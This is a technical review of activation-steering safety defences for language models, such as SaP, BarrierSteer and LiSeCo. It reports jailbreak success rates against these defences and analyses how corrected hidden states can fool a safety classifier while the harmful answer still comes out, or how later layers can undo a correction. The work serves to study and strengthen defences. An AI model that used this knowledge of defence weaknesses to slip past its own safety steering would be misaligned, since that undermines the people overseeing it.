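The better the classifier separates the two classes, the emptier the gap between them. Suppose the scores of the two classes form bell curves of equal width and size. The table below gives the density of states at the boundary relative to that at the centre of either class.

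| Classifier accuracy | Density at the boundary, relative to a class centre |
|---|---|
| 91.2% (SaP's polytope on Llama-2-7B) | 78% |
| 97.3% (the neural classifier SaP was compared with) | 31% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

At the accuracies that Chen and colleagues report, there is hardly a gap between the scores of safe and unsafe states. A state on the boundary has a common score, although it may still be unusual in other directions. Labelling every token in a harmful answer as unsafe probably narrows the gap further, because full stops and common words then appear in both classes. Real states may cluster more tightly than bell curves suggest, so the argument could still hold for some models and layers. It would be strongest for a classifier that almost never makes a mistake.

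BarrierSteer often stops short of the boundary between unsafe and safe states. At its default α of 0.01, it may cover only 1% of the distance to that boundary, which leaves the corrected state in the unsafe region. Tran and colleagues' constraint includes a threshold that could move the target past the boundary into the safe region, but they set it to zero.

The argument is weak for a state that starts close to the boundary. In the two-dimensional example, a state with a score of 3.9 needs a correction of length 0.1, which changes the narrow coordinate by 0.08 standard deviations. If such a state ends in a sparse region, it was already in one before the correction. The argument about narrow directions has the same limit, so whether corrections leave the normal range depends heavily on the distribution of violation sizes. If the software corrects most answers just as they cross the boundary,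 most corrections may be too small to move the state out of that range. A jailbreak that puts the first token deep inside the unsafe region requires a much larger correction.

### The same problem as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. In 2016, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, Alhussein Fawzi and Pascal Frossard published DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change to an image that will do this. For a classifier f with two classes, it treats the boundary as flat and moves the image x by

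r = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

DeepFool then recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. One step of DeepFool is the same as BarrierSteer's correction for an unsafe state when α = 1 and there is no velocity, with b in place of f and a hidden state in place of the image. Both methods also have the same optimisation problem, which is to find the shortest change that moves a point across a classifier's boundary.

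An adversarial image of a cat still looks like a cat to a person, even though the classifier labels it a dog. Similarly, a corrected hidden state might pass the safety classifier and still contain everything the later layers need to write the harmful program. This failure differs from leaving the normal range. A correction that is tiny compared with normal variation in every direction keeps the state close to where it started, and the risk is that the text stays the same. Both failures occur together only when the classifier depends on directions that later layers ignore and the correction moves the state far along them.

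Chen and colleagues compared their polytope with an ordinary neural classifier, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with about as many parameters. They trained the MLP with the standard cross-entropy loss, then used it in SaP's steering procedure. It was more accurate than the polytope on Llama-2-7B, Ministral-8B (92.9% against 90.8%) and Qwen2-1.5B (87.6% against 84.0%), but it usually gave a much worse defence. GCG and AutoPrompt in the table are automated searches for text that makes a model comply.

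| Model and attack | Attack success, no defence | With the polytope | With the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GCG | 30% | 0.4% | 27.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, AutoPrompt | 16.5% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, adaptive | 60% | 2% | 0% |
| Ministral-8B, GCG | 67.5% | 1.9% | 60.4% |
| Ministral-8B, AutoPrompt | 48.3% | 2.8% | 74.3% |
| Ministral-8B, adaptive | 100% | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, GCG | 25% | 1.0% | 10.6% |
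| Qwen2-1.5B, adaptive | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a defence needs a good geometric model of the hidden states, not just an accurate classifier. They are clearly right that an accurate classifier is not enough. The MLP's corrections may have been adversarial examples, which made the MLP classify the hidden states as safe without changing what the model was about to write, but there is also a more ordinary possible explanation.

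SaP's search takes a fixed number of steps, so with plain gradient steps, a steeper classifier moves the state further. SaP's loss for Llama-2-7B requires a margin of 60, so the polytope's scores must be large and its slopes are probably steep. The MLP's cross-entropy training has no such requirement. The same settings could therefore move the state a long way with the polytope but hardly at all with the MLP.

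Another experiment by Chen and colleagues fits this explanation. They removed the concept encoder from SaP, leaving flat facets on the raw hidden state. GCG then succeeded 26.5% of the time on Llama-2-7B, and AutoPrompt succeeded 73.3% of the time on Ministral-8B. Both figures are close to the MLP's, and neither varied across five training runs. If two quite different classifiers give nearly the same results, and retraining one makes no difference, the most likely reason is that neither correction changed the text much. The results for adaptive attacks fit less well, because the MLP did about as well as the polytope against them. Comparing the lengths of the two kinds of correction would help settle this, but Chen and colleagues don't report them.

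A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its direction steers the model, even when the length of the correction is fixed. Kazei fitted one probe to Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states before the final normalisation and another to the same states after it. The probes were almost equally accurate, at 88.9% and 89.4%. Kazei then pushed held-out wrong-answer states along each probe's direction by 0.9 times the typical length of a state. The first direction changed the next token to a refusal opening in 41% of cases, and the second did so in 92%.

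Neural classifiers can work well for steering if researchers train and use them differently. BarrierSteer's barriers are also neural networks, but Tran and colleagues train them with a hinge loss and use a correction formula that doesn't depend on the barrier's scale. On Ministral-8B, BarrierSteer cut the success rate of attacks from 51.2% to 0.8%, compared with 23.9% in their rerun of SaP. In the test with 14 categories of harm, replacing the neural barriers with linear probes raised the share of harmful answers from 0.86% to 2.89%. The merging rule in that test can greatly lengthen corrections, so part of this difference may come from their length rather than the shape of the boundary.

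In these results, BarrierSteer's corrections clearly change what the model writes, which is evidence that crossing a neural classifier's boundary does more than fool the classifier. This doesn't show that the corrected states are normal, because a state far outside the natural range can also stop a harmful answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SaP's steering can make the output incoherent under many attacks, especially on Ministral-8B. On that model, SaP cut attack success rates from 34–68% to under 3% for every attack except the adaptive one.

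### How to measure the departure

The simplest measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the original and corrected states. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In many layers, all hidden states share a large common component, so even unrelated states have a cosine close to 1. Differences that affect the model's computation then fall within a very small part of the scale.

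The norm ratio is the length of the corrected state divided by the length of the original, so it does not measure changes in direction. A change at right angles to the state, equal to 15% of its length, makes the state only about 1% longer. Natural lengths vary far more than that. Kazei measured lengths of 1,640 ± 220 at the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B.

Covariance-weighted distance accounts for the natural spread, but it works poorly in high dimensions for two reasons. First, it adds up the deviations in all directions, so a large deviation in one direction may barely change the total. In a Gaussian model with 4,096 dimensions, a typical state is about 64 standard deviations from the mean, give or take 0.7. Adding the shift of 6.8 standard deviations from the 100-direction example raises this distance to about 64.4, which is well within the normal range.

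Estimating the covariance is also difficult. Kazei's 549 states can vary in at most 548 directions, so at least 1,500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions have no measured variation. Under the strict formula, any movement in those directions is infinitely far. Researchers can add a small constant to every variance or drop the empty directions, but either choice may determine the result, and dropping them would hide the departures from the normal range that the researchers are trying to detect. Tran and colleagues' 2.75 million states per model would avoid the shortage, although tokens from the same answer are far from independent samples.

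Checking each principal direction separately would reveal a shift of 6.8 standard deviations in one of them, because a natural state with 4,096 independent Gaussian directions should have only about one deviation larger than 3.7. A shift of 3.2 standard deviations, as in the two-dimensional example, would not stand out.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used the first two measures to check their own interventions in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, a study of how Gemma 3 27B judges its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. In one experiment, they used activation addition at the line break after the answer. The vector was the difference between the average states of confident and unconfident trials, scaled to 6% or 15% of the typical length of a state. To see whether such edits left the natural range, they compared the cosine similarities and norm ratios with those between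 pairs of natural states from 3,000 trials.

At layer 25, where the effect was strongest, every cosine was above 0.99 and every norm ratio was between 0.91 and 1.10. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the interventions stayed well within natural variation. The norm ratios support this, as do the cosines for the weaker steering, which were 0.998 to 0.999. The cosines for the stronger steering are less clear support, because they were 0.992 to 0.995, while 95% of natural pairs scored above about 0.997. A cosine of 0.992 corresponds to an angle of 7.3°, compared with 3.6° for 0.998, the natural cut-off at that position.

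Cosine similarity and norm ratio can miss changes that affect a model's behaviour. Another intervention in the same study replaced the hidden state after the answer with an average over 100 trials, which removes everything specific to the question. The average had a cosine of 0.999 with the original and a norm ratio of 0.995, yet the replacement partly disrupted the model's confidence reports.

Kumaran and colleagues have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on either measure. They scrambled the answer so that the model could no longer judge it, then restored the original hidden state at a single position. Restoring it at the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, but restoring it at the next token recovered none. The scrambling had disturbed both positions equally, as measured by cosine similarity. General disruption would probably affect both, so the effect probably comes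 from what the state at the line break represents. This is good evidence that researchers can change a model's behaviour without simply breaking it. But it only covers interventions designed to be moderate, not corrections whose length depends on how unsafe a classifier judges a state to be.

Chen and colleagues report no measurement of how far SaP's corrected states are from natural ones. BarrierSteer's main experiments don't measure this distance either; they cover attack success, over-refusal, benchmark scores and speed. Tran and colleagues note that a larger α can move the state far from its uncorrected position, but they judge the consequences by benchmark scores. Cheng and Amo Alonso expect LiSeCo to stay close to normal behaviour because its corrections are short, but the two-dimensional example shows that short corrections don't guarantee this.

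## What do later layers do with a corrected state?

A correction at layer 20 of Llama-2-7B leaves twelve layers to process the corrected state before the model produces its next token. In each of them, normalisation rescales the whole state, including the parts that the correction didn't change. If the correction is as long as the original state and at right angles to it, the corrected state is √2 times as long as the original, and normalisation reduces the original content to 71% of its former strength. If the correction is ten times as long, only 10% remains. A long correction therefore weakens everything else the state carried, such as the topic of the text and the grammar of the current sentence.

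Many feed-forward units output almost nothing until their input passes a threshold. If h₂ follows a standard normal distribution, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, a unit that computes max(0, h₂ − 3) is active in about 0.13% of natural states. The shortest correction in that example activates this unit by raising h₂ to 3.2, but the covariance-weighted correction raises h₂ only to 0.09 and leaves it inactive. Once active, the unit adds its own vector to the state, and training included few natural examples that could shape how that vector affects the text.

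For its attention step, each layer computes two vectors for every token: a key, which determines how strongly later tokens draw on this position, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. The software caches both so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Correcting one token's state as it leaves layer 20 changes only part of this cache:

| Cached keys and values | Effect of the correction |
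|---|---|
| Earlier tokens, all layers | None |
| Corrected token, layers 1–20 | None |
| Corrected token, layers 21–32 | Changed |
| Later tokens, layers 1–21 | Changed only if the model writes different text |
| Later tokens, layers 22–32 | Changed |

The next token's state at layer 20 is therefore the same as it would have been without the correction, unless the correction changed the token the model chose. A method that corrects a single layer can affect its classifier's results on later tokens only by changing the text. LiSeCo corrects several layers, so its correction at layer 12 can also affect the next token's state at layer 20 through the cache.

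If the software corrects activations only at the answer's tokens, the keys and values of the harmful request also stay unchanged, and every later layer can still draw on them. An experiment that tried to remove refusals suggests this matters. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B on 104 harmful prompts. When they steered only the last position at each step, refusals fell from 100% to zero, but only 14% of the answers were harmful. When they applied the same rule at every position, 77% were harmful. They suggest that a model represents "not refusing" and "complying" differently. Another possible reason is that the unsteered positions still carried information that favoured a harmless answer. A safety correction could have the reverse problem, because later layers could still attend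 to the details of the harmful request.

Later layers may not respond to a correction, or they may carry it forward predictably, reverse it, or pass it through units that ordinary text rarely activates. Several of these can happen to one correction at once, because its components lie in different directions.

### Harmless and harmful departures

The earlier disc example, from Grant and colleagues, combined coordinates from two natural states to produce a state outside the natural region. Interpretability researchers make this kind of edit, called coordinate patching, to find out what a hidden state represents. Grant and colleagues prove that for nearly every shape the natural region could have, some patches produce states outside it.

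The proof assumes that patching never leaves the region. We can then build any combination of coordinate values that each occur in some natural state. We start with a natural state that has the right first value, copy in the second value from another natural state, then the third, and so on. Every step stays inside the region, so the region contains every such combination. The only convex regions (those without dents or holes) that do are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

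The theorem guarantees only that at least one patch leaves the region. If natural states fill the disc evenly, about 9.5% of patches between random pairs do. The theorem also doesn't cover minimal-norm corrections, which compute new values instead of copying natural ones.

Their measurements of three kinds of edit, all of which moved states away from the natural distribution, are more directly relevant. The edits, in Llama-based models, were:

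- adding the difference between two groups' average states
- replacing a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each state from a small number of features
- swapping the part of a state that encodes a chosen variable, using a method called Boundless DAS

The measure was earth mover's distance, the average distance the points in one set would have to move to match another set. The first edit is the same operation as activation addition, so the result is evidence that at least one common form of steering moves activations off the natural distribution. These methods can still produce the intended behaviour with high accuracy, so leaving the distribution doesn't necessarily break the model.

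A change to an activation h is harmless to a computation if it leaves the output the same. For a weight matrix W, the harmless changes are the vectors v for which Wv = 0, because then W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues extend this definition to all the remaining layers together. Suppose those layers use only the sign of one coordinate, which is about 2 on some inputs and about 8 on others. Replacing an 8 with a 2 may create a combination of coordinates that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because both values are positive.

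A language model probably has few directions in which changing the state is completely harmless. Each layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 feed-forward units that read a state with 4,096 coordinates, so almost any change to the state will alter the input to some of them.

To show how a departure can do harm, Grant and colleagues built a tiny network by hand. It labels a four-coordinate state A if any of three units is active:

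u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates u₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates u₂. The natural B states, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate nothing, and no natural state activates u₃. Adding the difference between the class averages to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now labels it A, as intended, but only because u₃ is active. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. A researcher who looked only at the label would wrongly conclude that the edit had worked by activating u₁ or u₂, as natural A states do.

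One suggestion is to project the edited state back onto the set of natural A states and their mixtures. The result, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), no longer activates u₃, but it doesn't activate u₁ or u₂ either, so the label returns to B. This state is halfway between the two natural A states, so later layers may treat a mixture of natural states differently from the natural states themselves.

Hidden pathways can also cause behavioural changes that appear only in some contexts, which Grant and colleagues call dormant. They add another layer to the network, with a third label, C, and a number v that stands for the context. The edited state switches from label A to C once v exceeds 0.75, while natural states don't switch until v exceeds 1.25. Testing the edit only at values of v up to 0.75 would miss this change, and nobody can test a language model in every context.

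Even a linear layer can respond badly to an unnatural state. Suppose a layer computes h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2, and h₁ equals h₂ on every natural input, so they cancel. If all four coordinates are 1, the output is 1, but raising h₂ alone to 3 changes the output to −1. This edit moves the state along a direction with no natural variation, which is the extreme case of the low-variation directions that classifiers tend to favour. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

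These pathway examples are all synthetic, and the evidence that divergence predicts failure comes from small networks trained on artificial data. In those networks, methods that produced more divergent edits worked less well on new classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation across 30 training runs. The measurements on Llama-based models don't show that any hidden pathway was active, but they do show that some divergence is avoidable. When Grant and colleagues added a small penalty on divergence while training Boundless DAS, divergence fell without a loss of accuracy.

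Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the purpose of the edit. Interpretability researchers need an edit to work through the model's normal mechanism, but a safety correction that causes refusals through an abnormal one may be acceptable if it is reliable. Dormant changes are a bigger concern for safety, because a correction could pass every benchmark and still fail on an untested kind of prompt.

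### Small changes often fade

Trained models also damp many small changes that are not completely harmless. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated hidden states at layer 2 by a chosen angle, without changing their length, and measured how far the state near the end of the model moved. It hardly moved at small angles. Researchers call this flat part of the response an activation plateau.

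The direction of the change affects where the plateau ends. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim computed directions for concepts such as gender and wealth from pairs of contrasting sentences, then compared changes along single directions with changes along mixtures of two. In all six models they tested, a mixed change had to be larger than a single-direction change to have the same effect. They describe the response with a sum of the p-th powers of the change's components, where p = 2 would mean that no direction is special. They found that p was about 2 for random directions and about 2.3 for concept directions.

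The difference between an exponent of 2 and one of 2.3 is small in practice. With an exponent of 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions must be 2^(1/2 − 1/2.3), or about 1.05, times as large as a pure change to have the same effect. If the same rule held for 100 directions, the factor would be 1.35. Sensitivity varies much more between individual directions, by a factor of up to about 70 on one measure.

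Activation addition uses a difference in means, which is how Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built their concept directions. A classifier's gradient can point partly in a different direction, as in Kazei's data, and some of its components may have little influence on later layers. Part of a shortest correction could then fade, even though all of it was needed to satisfy the classifier. But the main experiments used texts of only five tokens, so the angles may differ at layer 20 in a long answer.

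### Forecasting a change with a linear model

If later layers respond to a change in proportion to its size, software can predict the result. For a layer φ, the forecast is

φ(h + d) ≈ φ(h) + A d,

where A is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes at h. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so what matters is how far the approximation holds.

Skifstad and colleagues computed Jacobians at 50 different states for each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared the directions that each one amplified most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity was about 0.8 in early and late layers, even for unrelated prompts. It was lower in the middle layers, at about 0.5 for prompts about the same concept. A Jacobian computed for one input can therefore roughly predict the effects of changes for many others, which is evidence that at least some changes to a hidden state have predictable effects.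 But the comparison covers only the few most amplified directions, so it provides little evidence about the narrow directions that a shortest correction may use.

Skifstad and colleagues use the forecast to plan changes at all layers together, the problem that Cheng and Amo Alonso simplified by treating each layer separately. At each layer they choose a target for v·h, where v is the unit direction of a concept such as non-toxicity. The shortest change that reaches the target points along v, by the half-space formula. Their controller instead adds

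u = (target − v·h) K v,

where the matrix K adjusts the push for what later layers will do to it. K comes from the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard tool in control theory. It minimises a weighted total of the squared distances from the targets and the squared sizes of the pushes. The software computes K for every layer in advance, working backwards from the last one, and reuses it for every token. It still measures v·h each time, so it can respond to errors in the forecast.

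They also prove a bound on how far the state can stray from a reference path, the average path of the desirable examples. Write δₖ for the deviation at layer k. The deviation at the next layer is

δₖ₊₁ = (Aₖ − Kₖ) δₖ + rₖ − εₖ.

Here rₖ is the part of the response that the linear forecast misses. The term εₖ arises because an average of real paths is not itself a path that the model would follow. The theorem assumes that rₖ is at most (Lₖ/2)‖δₖ‖², where Lₖ measures how quickly the slopes change. It concludes that

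‖δₖ‖ ≤ ‖Φₖ,₁‖ ‖δ₁‖ + Σ ‖Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁‖ (‖εᵢ‖ + (Lᵢ/2)‖δᵢ‖²),

where the sum runs over the layers i before k, and Φₖ,ⱼ multiplies together the matrices (A − K) for layers j to k − 1. If those matrices shrink deviations strongly enough, early errors die out.

Because of the squared term, the forecast is reliable only for small changes. With L = 0.1, its error is at most 0.05 for a deviation of 1, or 5% of the deviation. The error can reach 5 for a deviation of 10 (50%) and 20 for a deviation of 20 (100%).

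The bound held in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B. Skifstad and colleagues estimated each L from the largest value they observed, so an unusual input could produce a larger one. On jailbreaks and Japanese prompts, the forecast errors grew and the bound became looser, although the actual tracking stayed stable. The bound also covers only one pass through the layers and does not predict what the finished text will contain.

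A linear forecast can entirely miss the response of a dormant unit. The unit max(0, h₂ − 3) has zero slope at h₂ = 0, so a linear forecast from that point predicts no response, however far the correction moves h₂.

Skifstad and colleagues tested whether the forecast helps by comparing their controller with one that has the same targets but no model of the layers. They varied the strength of both on highly toxic prompts. The table below compares settings that gave similar toxicity and includes the share of distinct word pairs in the output, which falls when a model repeats itself.

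| Model | Controller | Toxic continuations | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 43.7% | 66% |
| | Without forecast | 1.0% | 40% |
| | With forecast | 0.8% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 39.7% | 69% |
| | Without forecast | 2.7% | 54% |
| | With forecast | 1.3% | 55% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 30.7% | 65% |
| | Without forecast | 1.0% | 63% |
| | With forecast | 1.5% | 56% |

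The forecast helped on both Llama models, but the simpler controller, which uses plain feedback, did better on Gemma-2-9B. Linear models of the layers are evidently good enough to steer with.

### Layers that pull states back

Later layers may also reverse a correction. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the hidden state. In five of seven model families, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the vectors are equally long, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one added. The pattern appears during pretraining. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the reversal changed roughly in proportion.

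They suggest this helps explain why steering often requires very large changes. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, so most of it would not affect a correction at layer 20 of a 32-layer model. The next layer may also respond differently to an outside correction than to a normal contribution. Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer fully cancels its predecessor's output in some directions and reinforces it in others. A linear forecast will still account for reversal if a layer always removes a fixed share of a change.

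Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for this kind of error correction over longer distances. They take a natural state h and move around a circle through it, centred on the origin:

γ(θ) = ‖h‖ (u sin θ + ĥ cos θ),

where ĥ is the direction of h and u is a direction at right angles to it. Every point on the circle has the same length. They pass these points through one or more layers and measure how much each one grows and how far neighbouring points spread apart. They call this a spherical probe. A basin is a region where the layers spread points apart less than in the surroundings, so that small differences matter less.

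Natural states grew moderately and lay in basins, often separated by ridges of strong stretching. To test whether this was special to natural states, Finlayson and colleagues drew synthetic states from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance, then tried to tell the two kinds apart by growth alone. They measured the separation with AUROC, the probability that the test ranks a random natural state above a random synthetic one. At the best layer, AUROC was 0.965 for Qwen 3 8B, 0.983 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.997 for OLMo 3 7B. Because the synthetic states match the natural mean and covariance, the layers must be responding to structure that covariance-weighted distance doesn't capture.

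As synthetic states passed through more layers, their growth approached that of natural states. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this drift as error correction. But the synthetic states never had any content to recover, so the drift isn't evidence that the layers can restore the content of a damaged state.

Their work on refusal is closer to safety correction. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, then mapped the stretching along it. The maps showed two basins, one with states from refusals and the other with states from compliant answers. Moving only the first token of an answer into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. Later tokens fell into the refusal basin without further steering, presumably because the model was continuing a refusal. This demonstration used individual requests, so it doesn't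 show how reliable the method is.

If later layers pull states into basins of compliance or refusal, a correction may need to stop at a different point from the one that minimal-norm corrections use. Suppose, hypothetically, that compliance sits at −1 on some scale, refusal at +1 and the ridge between them at 0, and that each layer turns x into 1.5x − 0.5x³. After eight layers, a correction that leaves the state at +0.1 ends at about +0.998, while one that stops at −0.1 ends at about −0.998 because the later layers undo it. The outcome depends on which side of the ridge the correction stops, and a safety classifier's boundary need not coincide with the ridge. LiSeCo stops exactly at its classifier's boundary, so a small mismatch between that boundary and the ridge could make the correction fail, or could make a very short correction work.

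Finlayson and colleagues tested basin-based stopping by steering text from English to Chinese. For each token, their software chose a steering strength that put the state at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. They compared this with a fixed strength tuned on other text. On text from outside the tuning set, basin-based steering cut the share of non-Chinese tokens from 8.2% to 6.6% and raised the share of Chinese tokens from 74.8% to 77.9%. On text like the tuning set, the improvements were about half a percentage point and one percentage point, respectively. The basins help in choosing a strength, but a well-tuned fixed strength gets most of the benefit.

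### Recovery in the written text

A model can also recover after steering has affected what it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain topics such as how to calculate probabilities. While each model answered, they boosted an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature at every token, strongly enough to pull most of the answer off topic. Sometimes the model wrote that it had made a mistake, started again and gave a better answer while the steering was still on.

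Llama-3.3-70B made such a recovery in 3.8% of its answers, and the four smaller models did so in under 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. The count includes only recoveries that the model announced, so it would miss any answer that returned to the topic without saying so.

McKenzie and colleagues then looked for features associated with these recoveries and found 26 that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. When they set these features to zero while the steering continued, restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, and successful recoveries fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing a similar set of random features didn't reduce recoveries. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recoveries still occurred without them.

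Whether a model restarts its answer seems to depend mainly on the text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did in a matched comparison. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. A model can therefore detect a bad answer from the text, without detecting the change to its hidden states.

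It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic afterwards. On a relevance scale, steered text scored 8.7 with no helpful beginning, 30.4 after an on-topic beginning of matched length, and 54.5 after the model's own restart. Recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the restart or from a process inside the model.

McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same behaviour could interfere with safety steering, but they tested only irrelevant topics. The model may not treat a clear refusal as a mistake to fix. The risk seems greater when a correction makes an answer strange without ending it, because the model may then start again and answer the harmful request. A method such as BarrierSteer would also check the new attempt, which would have to pass the classifier too.

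### When each effect is likely

The length of a correction relative to the hidden state is the best available guide to how later layers will respond. If the correction turns the state by only a few degrees, later layers will probably damp it or respond in proportion. A longer correction makes the linear forecast less reliable and is more likely to move the state into another basin or activate dormant units. Direction also matters, because a short change along a direction to which later layers are sensitive can have more effect than a long one along a direction they barely use.

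BarrierSteer's default setting often produces very short corrections, but it stopped every attack that had succeeded on Gemma-2-9B, so later layers clearly didn't ignore all the corrections. The longer corrections, which occur when an answer suddenly becomes less safe, may cause most of this effect, or small effects may add up over many tokens. Tran and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by recording the angle of each correction and testing the short and long ones separately.

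A linear forecast should work best for small corrections on ordinary prompts. Jailbreaks are harder to forecast because the state may already be unusual before the correction, and the correction may need to be large. Basins and the content of the earlier tokens matter more in those cases.

Error correction by later layers can help or harm safety, because those layers treat a safety correction the same way as accidental damage. If a correction has disrupted the grammar of a sentence, later layers may use the surrounding text to repair the grammar. But the surrounding text also includes the harmful request, so the same process may restore the harmful answer. Researchers could check for this with a second classifier at a later layer, such as layer 28. If the state is classified as safe at layer 20 but unsafe at layer 28, the layers in between have undone the correction.

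## What does a guarantee at one layer promise about the text?

Control engineers call a safe set forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. In the example of the robot driving towards a wall, the controller limits how fast the distance b may fall. If it obeys that limit at every instant, the distance after time τ is at least b(0)e^(−ατ), which shrinks but never reaches zero, so the robot never touches the wall. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control engineering, describes such a controller as a safety filter.

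That guarantee doesn't carry over directly to a method that edits a hidden state only once per token.

### What Theorem 1 proves

Tran and colleagues prove a local version of this guarantee for BarrierSteer. They assume that the merged barrier B is smooth, which their choice of network ensures. They also assume that, near the current state, the hidden state moves smoothly and the difference between two consecutive tokens' states describes this motion well. They assume this for one step at a time, not for a whole answer.

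The velocity u that the QP selects then satisfies ∇B·u + αB(h) ≥ 0. If the state follows this rule for one unit of time,

B(h′) ≥ e^(−α) B(h).

If a state's B is positive, it stays positive, and if it is negative, the violation shrinks to at most e^(−α) times its previous size.

| α | e^(−α) | A violation of 2 shrinks to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

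The theorem therefore guarantees progress towards the safe set, not arrival, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge.

In a robot, this progress adds up, so at α = 0.01 a violation halves in about 69 steps. It may not add up in a language model, because a correction at layer 20 affects the next token's state at that layer only if it changes the text.

The factor e^(−α) also assumes that the controller recomputes the gradient all along the path, but BarrierSteer computes it only once. If the boundary is flat, this doesn't weaken the guarantee, and for α up to 1 a single step from the current state shrinks the violation to 1 − α of its size, slightly better than the theorem requires. If the boundary is curved, no fixed factor holds. B can rise at the start of the step and fall later, so the state may even end up less safe than before.

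### The step in the proof and the step in the software

The proof adds u to the current token's state, h_t, but the software adds it to the previous token's state, h_(t−1), so the guarantee can fail.

In the flat-boundary example with α = 1, b rose from −5 at the previous token to −2 at the current one. That rise already met the condition, so the software left the state unchanged, with b at −2. In the proof, the state keeps moving at the same velocity and b reaches +1, above the theorem's bound of −0.74. A robot would soon enter the safe set this way, but a token's hidden state does not keep moving, so b stays at −2.

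BarrierSteer also omits the part of a safety filter that makes a set forward invariant. A robot's filter brakes while the robot is still safe, but BarrierSteer doesn't alter states it classifies as safe. The next token's state can therefore land deep in the unsafe region, and BarrierSteer corrects it only afterwards.

LiSeCo's guarantee, which applies to the hidden state, is simpler and stronger. Its boundary is a plane, so the half-space formula puts the state in the allowed range in one step, wherever it started. Cheng and Amo Alonso reserve the word "control" for methods with this property and call everything else "steering".

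### From a hidden state to a text

A guarantee about the text would need all of the following to be true:

- The corrected state satisfies the constraint.
- The classifier is accurate on corrected states as well as natural ones.
- The later layers preserve the property that the classifier detects.
- Sampling preserves it over hundreds of tokens.

LiSeCo's formula guarantees that the constraint holds, and BarrierSteer's guarantees part of it. Neither proof covers anything else on the list. Tran and colleagues say that a worst-case guarantee would need a barrier whose safe set matched the safety of the text for every possible prompt and answer. They consider this unrealistic because safety data are finite and later layers and decoding can still change the outcome.

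Cheng and Amo Alonso give a sufficient condition under which controlling the state also controls the text. For every vector h, the probe's score must equal the score of the text that the remaining layers would produce from h. A linear probe's score depends only on W·h, so all vectors with the same W·h would have to lead to equally toxic text, however much they differed in other ways. The condition also covers vectors that no text ever produces. And it treats the output of the remaining layers as a finished text, although one pass through the model gives only the probabilities of the next token, so it leaves out sampling. Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge that assumptions this strong rarely hold in practice.

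Sampling matters because small risks accumulate. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of slipping past the defence, a 500-token answer would have a 39% chance of at least one slip. Most slips would be harmless, since one bad token seldom makes an answer harmful and the classifier checks again at the next token. But some tokens matter far more than others. In Finlayson and colleagues' demonstration, moving only the first token of an answer into the refusal basin was enough to produce a refusal, and a slip there might lead to a harmful answer instead.

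### Why the classifier may be wrong about corrected states

The classifier's accuracy on corrected states is the weakest item on the list. In training, the classifier learns which features accompany harmful text in natural states, but not which features cause the model to write that text.

In a hypothetical model whose activations have two coordinates, later layers produce a harmful answer whenever h₁ is negative and ignore h₂, a by-product of earlier processing. Natural unsafe states are at (−1, −1) and natural safe states at (1, 1). A classifier that labels a state safe when b(h) = 0.2h₁ + 0.8h₂ ≥ 0 classifies all of these states correctly. The shortest correction moves the unsafe state to about (−0.71, 0.18), where b = 0 and the label is safe. But h₁ is still negative, so the model still produces the harmful answer.

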